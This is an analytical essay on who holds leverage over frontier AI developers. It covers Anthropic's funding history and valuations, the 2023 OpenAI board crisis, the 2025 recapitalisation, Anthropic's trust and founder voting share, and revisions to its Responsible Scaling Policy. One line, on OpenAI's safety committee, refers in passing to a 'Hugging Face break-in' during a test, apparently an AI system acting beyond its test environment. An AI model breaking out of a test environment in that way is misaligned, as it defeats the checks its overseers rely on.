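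When FTX collapsed in November 2022, it was $8 billion short of what it owed customers, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. He had used customers' money for investments that included Anthropic, and the managers of the bankrupt company had to sell the Anthropic shares to repay those customers. The main buyers in the first sale were an Abu Dhabi investment company ($500 million), the trading firm Jane Street ($100 million) and funds managed by Fidelity ($50 million), according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The whole stake sold for $1.34 billion and would have been worth about $35 billion by late 2026.

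So the biggest investment in Anthropic from anyone in the effective altruism movement passed to ordinary financial investors within about two years. The bankruptcy managers owed a duty to FTX's creditors and had no obligation to look for buyers who cared about safety. By the time of the sale, the stake had also fallen from 13.5% of the company to about 8%, because Anthropic kept issuing new shares. An investor who wants to keep the same fraction has to buy more shares at the new price each time the company issues them.

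### How the price rose

A funder loses leverage once the company has spent the money, unless the funder holds a vote or some other lasting right. Such rights are easiest to get early, when few others want to invest and nobody else has claimed control.

The table shows what 1% of Anthropic cost at each valuation, and how much of the company Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have bought. The valuations up to May 2026 come from Singh and Business Standard's *Who are the key investors backing AI startup Anthropic ahead of IPO?*. The last is the undiluted figure, which excludes stock options and similar claims, from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*.

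| Date | Valuation | Price of 1% | Share for $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $461 million | $4.6 million | 6.5% |
| 2022 | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| 2023 | $4.5 billion | $45 million | 0.7% |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $615 million | 0.05% |
| Early 2026 | $380 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.008% |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $9.7 billion | 0.003% |
| November 2026 | $1.1 trillion | $11 billion | 0.003% |

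Anthropic's price rose about 2,100-fold between the first round and May 2026. Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in March 2026. At that valuation, $30 million would also buy very little of OpenAI (0.0035%).

A donor's money looks even smaller next to Anthropic's spending. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. That is about 4,200 times its first round and 17,000 times Open Philanthropy's grant. In November the company disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The two totals are hard to compare because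 part of the later one covers commitments running to 2045. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) adds that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total was conditional, for example on financing or permits.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, or about $194 million a day. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant would cover less than four hours of those payments.

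Large investments in Anthropic have not always come with votes. Allocations' *Anthropic S-1 cap table* cites court disclosures from early 2025 that Google owned about 14% of the company but had no votes, board seat or right to send a board observer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says Amazon's $8 billion in convertible notes turns into nonvoting shares. Yet Spark Capital, which led the 2023 round and invested only $75 million, has a director on the board. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) describes it as the only venture firm known to have one. Sequoia paid $3 billion in 2026 for about 1% of the company. Since the stock market listing in November, Anthropic's founders have held a narrow majority of shareholder votes, regardless of how many shares others buy.

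Google and Amazon have leverage as suppliers of chips and data centres. Their contracts, like Microsoft's, require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it leaves idle, and Anthropic can cancel only if the supplier commits a serious breach. Delaying or cancelling its contract with SpaceX would cost less, since that contract can end on 90 days' notice from March. A company can slow its research and still sell access to its existing models, so Rosenbacke and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that companies cannot slow down because the capital behind frontier AI is a bet on speed. But a director who proposed a long pause would have to explain how Anthropic would pay for the computing.

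The early prices also look better in hindsight than they did at the time. A donor who in 2017 chose Vicarious, the third company on Open Philanthropy's list, would have gained no influence over a frontier developer. Anyone looking for a similar bargain now has to choose among obscure companies, most of which will remain obscure.

### Whether the money did harm

Critics say that safety-minded funders sped up the race they were worried about by adding competitors to it. In the critics' account, these funders backed DeepMind, then OpenAI when they came to distrust DeepMind's owner, then Anthropic when they came to distrust OpenAI. Funders also lent the companies credibility with researchers who might otherwise have stayed away.

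The usual reply is that others would have paid. The commenter who had reread the correspondence thinks OpenAI would almost certainly have started without Open Philanthropy, since its original backers had in theory promised up to $1 billion. More probably, OpenAI would have needed new money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019.

Another participant in the discussion was less sure, and compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors. With no other money, $30 million gives a 26% chance of at least one success. If OpenAI already has $100 million, the extra $30 million raises the chance from 63% to 73%, and if it already has $300 million, by only about one percentage point. So the harm depends mostly on how much other money OpenAI could have raised. The first commenter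 rejected the analogy, having watched investors on Vicarious's board put in money on the basis of a good story and modest milestones.

For OpenAI, the reply is fairly convincing about speed but strengthens the charge about credibility. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, it must have been getting the funder's endorsement instead. By Hoffman's count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which made the endorsement conspicuous. The reply also implies that the funder had little leverage.

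Anthropic's early funding is harder to defend. No venture firm led a round until 2023, and Singh reports that several were more interested in OpenAI at the time. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried led the two earlier rounds, which together raised $704 million. Perhaps other investors would have appeared, but at a lower valuation or a year later, and a year matters in this industry. Defenders of the funding can still argue that having a careful developer at the frontier was worth speeding up AI development. Whether they are right depends on what Anthropic has done with its position.

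One investor declined Anthropic's invitation to join its first funding round. The investor did not want to signal that another AI company was a good idea or that its founders would be careful enough, and suspected that Anthropic made such invitations to gain implicit endorsements. Others replied that a small investor could have bought shares and criticised the company openly without affecting how much it raised. One asked for proof that the investor had refused because of safety rather than doubts about the return, and the earliest mention of the safety motive that the investor could find was from 2023.

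Refusing was expensive. FTX's stake, bought at a higher price, would have grown seventyfold even after dilution, and a donor could have spent such a gain on safety research. But refusing is the only one of these choices that avoids the endorsement entirely, and it works better if people hear about it at the time, because nobody else can be warned by a refusal that stays private for two years.

### Bostrom's proposal for public shareholding

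The investor told this story in 2025 while objecting to a proposal for many more people to own shares in AGI companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) suggests that one or more companies build AGI while people, funds and governments around the world buy their shares. Foreign states could each buy perhaps up to 20%. The host government would promise not to seize the company, and the company would adopt stronger internal checks than a large firm normally has.

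Bostrom thinks property law, which is old and familiar, may survive the arrival of AGI better than a new institution designed for it. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a reason to defend the arrangement, and rival countries would have less reason to race if they shared in the profits.

He argues that this would be fairer than a national project. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they owned AGI equally and nobody else owned any, the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) would be about 0.96. For share ownership worldwide, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. Both outcomes are very unequal, and worldwide share ownership would still leave out most poor people unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

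The investor objected that the scheme legitimises a windfall for founders and early backers who, in the investor's view, had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that people had invested under the existing rules and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily.

The proposal is also weak as a source of influence, because millions of small shareholders cannot easily agree to withhold anything, and the company receives no money when they buy existing shares from each other. Half of Bostrom's plan relies on governments to set safety rules, so without binding law only ownership remains. Anthropic's listing shows how little influence ownership may bring. The public can share in the profits, and index funds will soon hold the stock for people who never chose it, but the founders can outvote them all. Bostrom allows for shares with unequal votes, though he would prefer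 both votes and profits to be widely spread.

### What donors can still buy

A donor can no longer buy a meaningful part of a frontier developer with $30 million, but the same sum could fund 100 researcher-years of safety work elsewhere, assuming a researcher costs $300,000 a year. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, more than it had paid to join OpenAI's board.

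Companies adopt safety research when it also improves the product. In 2017, researchers including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. It needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Developers later used the method to turn raw language models into helpful chatbots. That is about as much influence as a safety method could have, but critics consider it harmful because it made the models easier to sell. Companies are much less likely to adopt a method that costs them money without improving the product.

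Third-party evaluators need outside money to stay independent. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a checker is independent only if the company neither pays it nor has authority over it. Without binding law, the payer will often be a donor. In September 2026, Amodei promised evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same level as employees, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Evaluators can warn and publish, but at most developers they still cannot stop a release.

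Training programmes work more slowly. MATS, one of the best known, trains people for careers in AI safety, and some later join frontier developers. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 6,600 positions in 2025, so a programme that placed 100 people a year would supply about 1.5% of that number. Employees hear about decisions before outsiders do, and a company that depends on their scarce skills has some reason to listen to them.

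But the number of graduates hired is a poor measure of influence, because a graduate who simply does the job well helps the company but may not change what it does. The programmes also save developers money on recruitment. If Anthropic employs more than half of the field's talent, as *Have we already lost?* estimates, donors may have paid to train many of the people who might otherwise have evaluated the company from outside.

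### The founders' pledge and the OpenAI Foundation

Safety funding may soon be far larger, and much of it may come from shares in the AI developers. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. HeadTopics' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) reports that each planned to sell about $250 million of stock at the listing and would keep more than $17 billion. Eighty percent of the stock the seven would keep is at least $95 billion, over 3,000 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The founders may give much of it to other causes, such as health, and their pledges set no date for giving it.

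A charity that holds Anthropic shares loses money when something slows Anthropic down. It would be awkward for such a charity to fund a lawsuit against the company, or an evaluator likely to recommend withholding Anthropic's next model. Even if the charity's staff are not corrupt, applicants will guess which proposals are unwelcome and not send them.

The founders could reduce the problem by selling the shares before donating and giving the cash to trustees who have no ties to the company and whom it cannot replace. Grants that run for many years would also help, since a critic with secure funding has less to fear. The founders would still control Anthropic, because their control rests on a special class of share rather than on the stock they plan to give away.

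The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a more direct conflict of interest. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company and announced plans to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. The foundation also appoints the company's board, a formal power that Open Philanthropy once had a quarter of. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so an evaluator that took the foundation's money would be judging decisions made by the people who approve its grants.

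## OpenAI's board against its investors and staff, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had been reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, and nobody challenged the decision in court. The episode tests how effective the legal power to remove a developer's chief executive is when the people who supply its money, computers and labour want that person to stay.

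### A board that did not answer to investors

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. It capped the investors' returns, and the charity's board controlled the subsidiary. In most companies shareholders elect the directors, who have a duty to look after the shareholders' money. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors and had no duty to increase profits, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. Altman had helped design this arrangement, which was supposed to protect OpenAI from commercial pressure. Microsoft, the largest investor, had a 49% stake in the subsidiary but no seat on the board.

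Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever held three of the board's six seats. Outsiders held the other three. They were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, who had joined in the year Holden Karnofsky gave up the seat that came with Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. Sutskever and the outsiders outnumbered Altman and Brockman four to two.

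The board's announcement, reproduced in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), gave one reason, that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Details came out over the next two and a half years. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, based on interviews with insiders. In that account, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

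In a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that former directors testified at the trial in 2026 that Altman had misled them.

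These complaints are about honesty, not about stopping a particular dangerous model. But directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them about safety approvals.

### From Friday to Wednesday

Altman learned of the dismissal on a call that Sutskever had scheduled the evening before. Shortly afterwards, the board told Microsoft but no other investor, and OpenAI's managers found out from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman, who lost the board chair in the same announcement, resigned that evening, and three senior researchers left too.

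By Saturday investors were campaigning for Altman's return. GZERO Media names Thrive Capital, Tiger Global, Khosla Ventures and Sequoia Capital among them. Altman wanted a new board as a condition of coming back. The directors refused, and late on Sunday they appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research unit, and it offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Synthedia's *Timeline of the 106-Hour OpenAI Saga, Altman Will Return, New Board Formed* gives an early count of 505 signatures from about 700 employees. The Ticker puts the later total at more than 700 of 770, or about 91%. Murati signed, although she had supplied much of the evidence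 against Altman. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly the same day that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The employees also had money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of up to $1 billion of their shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and GZERO Media reported that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. A $1 billion sale would average about $1.3 million each for 770 people, though individual amounts would have varied widely. Staff who left for Microsoft might have lost much of the value of their shares. They therefore had good reason to threaten to leave but much less reason to do it. Even so, the directors would have taken a huge risk by assuming they would stay.

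OpenAI announced a settlement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. The old board won Altman's agreement to an outside investigation and initially kept him and Brockman from regaining their board seats. In March 2024 the law firm that carried out the investigation concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

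### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

A chief executive who is fired normally loses access to money, machines and staff, but Microsoft offered Altman all three within three days. The board could choose who ran OpenAI, but it could not supply computing power, capital or researchers to whoever it chose. CRN's *7 Things To Know About OpenAI’s Turmoil* cites a report that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted rivals by Monday.

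The employees' threat to leave seems to have influenced the directors more than the investors' anger did. The directors held out against the investors for two days and even appointed a new chief executive during the investors' campaign, but they gave way about two days after Microsoft's offer and the employees' letter. Investors, suppliers and staff were all pressing for the same outcome by then, so their effects can't be separated precisely.

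The directors' one remaining option was to let OpenAI fall apart. Their charter put the mission above profit, so they could have argued that no OpenAI was better than an unsafe one. But threatening this would have had little force, because Microsoft, whose directors do have a duty to shareholders, was ready to hire the researchers to carry on much the same work. Synthedia pointed out at the time that the board might have created the very thing it wanted to restrain.

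### Microsoft as a supplier of computing power

OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres, and part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment was in computing credits. OpenAI couldn't have moved to another supplier in a weekend, because chips were scarce and large clusters take months to arrange. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that Microsoft had the rights, people and computing power to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared.

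Microsoft never publicly threatened to cut OpenAI off, and doing so would have hurt Microsoft too. Its main new product, Copilot, ran on GPT-4, as CRN noted. Microsoft could apply pressure with much less harm to itself by offering the same computing power to the departing staff. The offer meant that 700 people could move together instead of each looking for work, and Microsoft could keep telling its customers that it stood by OpenAI.

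This leverage was unusually strong because OpenAI relied heavily on one supplier, Microsoft, which was also its largest investor and could employ the staff itself. A developer that buys from several suppliers, as Anthropic now does, has less to fear from any one of them. The more serious limitation, for anyone who hopes that suppliers will make AI safer, is that suppliers earn money when developers use more computing power. Microsoft used its position to keep OpenAI's work going under the chief executive it preferred. A supplier could in principle write a safety condition into its contract and enforce it in the same way, but Microsoft's conduct in 2023 gives no reason to expect one to do so unprompted.

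### Whether a better-prepared board would have won

Many observers blame the directors' execution more than their lack of leverage. The directors surprised their own managers, published an accusation without an example, and had no permanent successor ready. Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) reports that on Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything about safety. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* quotes him blaming a breakdown in communication. Employees who heard this from a senior executive and almost nothing from the board had little reason to side with the directors. Sutskever said in the deposition that the process was rushed and that the directors lacked experience.

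This criticism is largely right. The directors had a reason to keep their plans secret before the vote, since Altman could have started organising against them as soon as he suspected something. But that does not explain why they stayed silent afterwards, when they had a 52-page memo to draw on. If they had published a few clear examples from it on Friday evening, Murati might have stayed on their side, along with many employees.

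To prepare well, though, the directors would have needed a successor whom the staff would follow, an understanding with Microsoft and some assurance that the share sale would go ahead. They would have had to secure people, computing power and money before using their legal power. The two explanations therefore largely agree about what went wrong, but disagree about whether the directors could have secured those things. With Microsoft and the main investors firmly behind Altman, at least two of the three were probably unavailable, and the directors' best chance was to persuade the staff.

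Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Gioino describes, think such arrangements tend to backfire. Their other example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end the licence under which a local company sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights. OpenAI's directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run the company safely, but he ended up in charge and they lost their seats. Two cases are limited evidence, but the Ben & Jerry's directors had 20 years to prepare and still lost, which suggests that haste does not fully explain the OpenAI board's defeat.

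Toner and McCauley concluded in a 2024 article for The Economist that self-regulation by AI companies would be unenforceable under the pressure of profit, and that governments had to take an active part.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, more than Open Philanthropy did, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company (Ruwitch 2026). These remedies would have gone far beyond what the directors had attempted.

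The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The cut-off dates for his claims fell in 2021 and 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk promised to appeal.

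The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The case shows that a donor has to sue within a few years, but it is weak evidence about whether a donor can hold a developer to its founding promises. Musk also owned a competing AI company by then, and OpenAI's lawyers said outside court that he was trying to sabotage a rival.

### The attorneys general and the 2025 recapitalisation

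The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, got further than Musk did. OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company so that it could raise more money. In December 2024 it proposed a for-profit company alongside an entirely separate nonprofit, which would do charitable work and have no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan. Both attorneys general can go to court to protect charitable assets, and OpenAI could hardly ask investors for tens of billions of dollars while either might sue to undo the deal.

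OpenAI completed a different plan in October 2025, after investigations that lasted about a year and a half in California's case. The OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft received 27% of the company, slightly more than the foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the officials obtained. The group considers the most important to be a rule that, on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to put that rule in its certificate of incorporation.

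The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the release of a new product. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, were to have no seat on the company's board within a year, and OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

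The attorneys general made a frontier developer act against its wishes. They did not need an AI statute because old charity laws gave them leverage. The result depended entirely on the state, whereas in November 2023 private parties overcame a right that company law had given the board. It also depended on timing, because OpenAI wanted something the officials could delay, and it may not need their approval again for a long time.

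It is harder to say whether the concessions will make a difference. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is illusory, since there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. Fried adds that Altman selected the current board, and thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms if they interfere with a stock market listing. The directors of 2023 were already free to ignore shareholders' interests on every subject, and that freedom did not help them. Now an outside official can also sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments. A lawsuit could protect a director who blocks a release, but it couldn't stop the staff from resigning.

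### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

During the weekend of Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Israel told Time that this structure gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue if the board neglected the purpose.

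Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, a spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), so it would have to act through the directors it elects.

The trust has been slow to use even its power to appoint directors. Under the schedule Time described, it could fill three of five board seats from November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce until April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, left the board in May. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, then counted three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, so the vacancy had in practice ended the trust's majority.

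The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was among the first trustees but left in 2024. The four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The fifth seat was vacant. None of the four has a background in keeping AI systems under control, which the trustees would have to judge if a training run went wrong.

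Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, sets out how the founders keep their majority of shareholder votes. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can outvote every other shareholder. Dario and Daniela Amodei would need the support of two more founders. If no majority forms, the share generally follows the votes of the public shareholders. The share lapses, after a transition, once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

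The trust's power depends on who can overrule it. Before Anthropic filed its S-1, Fried described a "kill switch" that let a large majority of investors abolish the trust and remove its directors. Fried approved, because trustees who can lose their jobs have a reason not to go too far. AI Lab Watch had already criticized the same arrangement, because a trust that shareholders can abolish may be unable to do anything they dislike. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees receive a special class of share that pays nothing and votes only on limited matters.

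If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's governing documents give its staff a power like the one OpenAI's employees exercised through their letter. Staff who side with the founders against the trust can win by voting, without threatening to leave. But the founders need staff votes to win, so staff could also protect the trust by siding with it. That would give Anthropic's employees a formal say over safety that OpenAI's employees never had.

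| | Who can stop a training run | Who can remove that person | Use of the power so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The chief executive, or the nonprofit's board | The board could dismiss the chief executive; no outsider could vote out the board | The board dismissed Altman, who returned within five days |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The chief executive or the company's board; the safety committee can stop a release | The company's board can dismiss the chief executive, and the foundation can replace that board | No publicly known dismissal, and no publicly known case of the committee overruling management |
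| Anthropic since its listing | The chief executive or the board | The board can dismiss the chief executive, and the trust can replace most of the board | The trust has appointed directors but is not known to have removed any |

OpenAI's committee has its clearest power at the point of release, which may be too late: the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

Anthropic's trustees would be in a stronger financial position than OpenAI's directors were in if they wanted to replace Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion in October, enough to cover about 22 months of computing bills at the coming year's rate, so investors could not leave it short of money over a weekend. No single supplier provides all its computing power, either. But the trustees would still need a successor whom the researchers would work for, and the researchers could find jobs at any rival.

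## Company safety policies and the decision to hold back a model

Executives, rather than directors or trustees, usually make the decisions about a particular model, and the leading developers have promised to follow a safety policy in making them. A safety policy is a company's published rules for when it will test, restrict, delay or stop a model. Anthropic issued the first prominent one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. No AI law required these policies. If such a policy constrains what a company does, the company can hold itself back without outsiders having to withhold anything from it.

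### From threshold to decision

The rules have an if-then form. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it, and promises particular safeguards if the model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back until they are.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic effects. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic ran a full assessment whenever a model's "effective compute" (which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. Staff had to make the case that the model was still well short of the threshold. If they could not, Anthropic had to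 apply stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic applied Level 3 for the first time in May 2025, without knowing whether it had to. When it announced a later version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

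This episode is the best evidence that a safety policy can change a product. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and it applied them in a doubtful case, when it could easily have found an excuse not to. But the evidence is Anthropic's own account, which also says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so we can learn little from it about what a company does when safeguards are very expensive or don't exist yet.

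Anthropic's chief executive and its "Responsible Scaling Officer", the employee who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it judged the risks correctly. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the rules that are meant to restrain them, and the board approves the changes after consulting the trust.

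### Nine versions in three years

They have done so often. The table lists the main changes, most of them from the policy's own changelog.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduced safety levels and a promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Doubled the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six; dropped a fixed safety margin in testing; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
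| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a second weapons threshold; dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the one below it |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause; introduced regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Revised two thresholds; let the trust demand outside reviews; reduced the number of staff who see full risk reports |

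Some of the changes did not weaken the policy, and some of the reasons for them are good. For example, Anthropic found that assessments every three months left its testers too little time to improve their methods. The change of May 2025 looks worse, because Anthropic relaxed the security standard in the same month that it first had to meet that standard. Anthropic explained that someone planning a biological attack is more likely to trick a public model than to steal one, and that few employees could steal one anyway. That is plausible, but a standard does not tightly bind a company that can narrow it just before it applies.

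### What the 2026 rewrite did to the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a fairly plain public commitment, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. The policy's original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training of more powerful models if its safety work could not keep up.

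Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split this promise into two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second, more demanding list sets out what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of these industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A promise to delay survives in an appendix. It covers only "highly capable" models, and it applies in two situations:

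- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

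The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. This is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which people most wanted the old promise to hold. Anthropic may then go ahead on the grounds that its model adds little to a danger that exists anyway. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report, and Anthropic must explain how its precautions compare with its rivals'. Since April the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it, but this is not a promise to pause.

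The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promise further. By July 2026 a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and seemed likely to speed it up further. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to a third of its former pace without AI's help, but AI's help kept the pace unchanged. Under the July text, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI was tripling the rate of progress, because the overall pace had not risen. The promise to delay also does not cover a model that is dangerous only because it could help to make weapons. For those models Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as Level 3.

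### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that governments and other companies would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, but its test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable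 states is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it preferred to change its promise openly rather than define the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them.

Critics of the rewrite were angrier about what they had been told before than about the reasoning behind it. One Anthropic employee defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity. The employee pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The employee also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic staff had described the policy in exactly those terms more than a dozen times. When the commenter accused the company of breaking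 a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, staff had pointed to the policy as the explicit commitment that people should hold Anthropic to.

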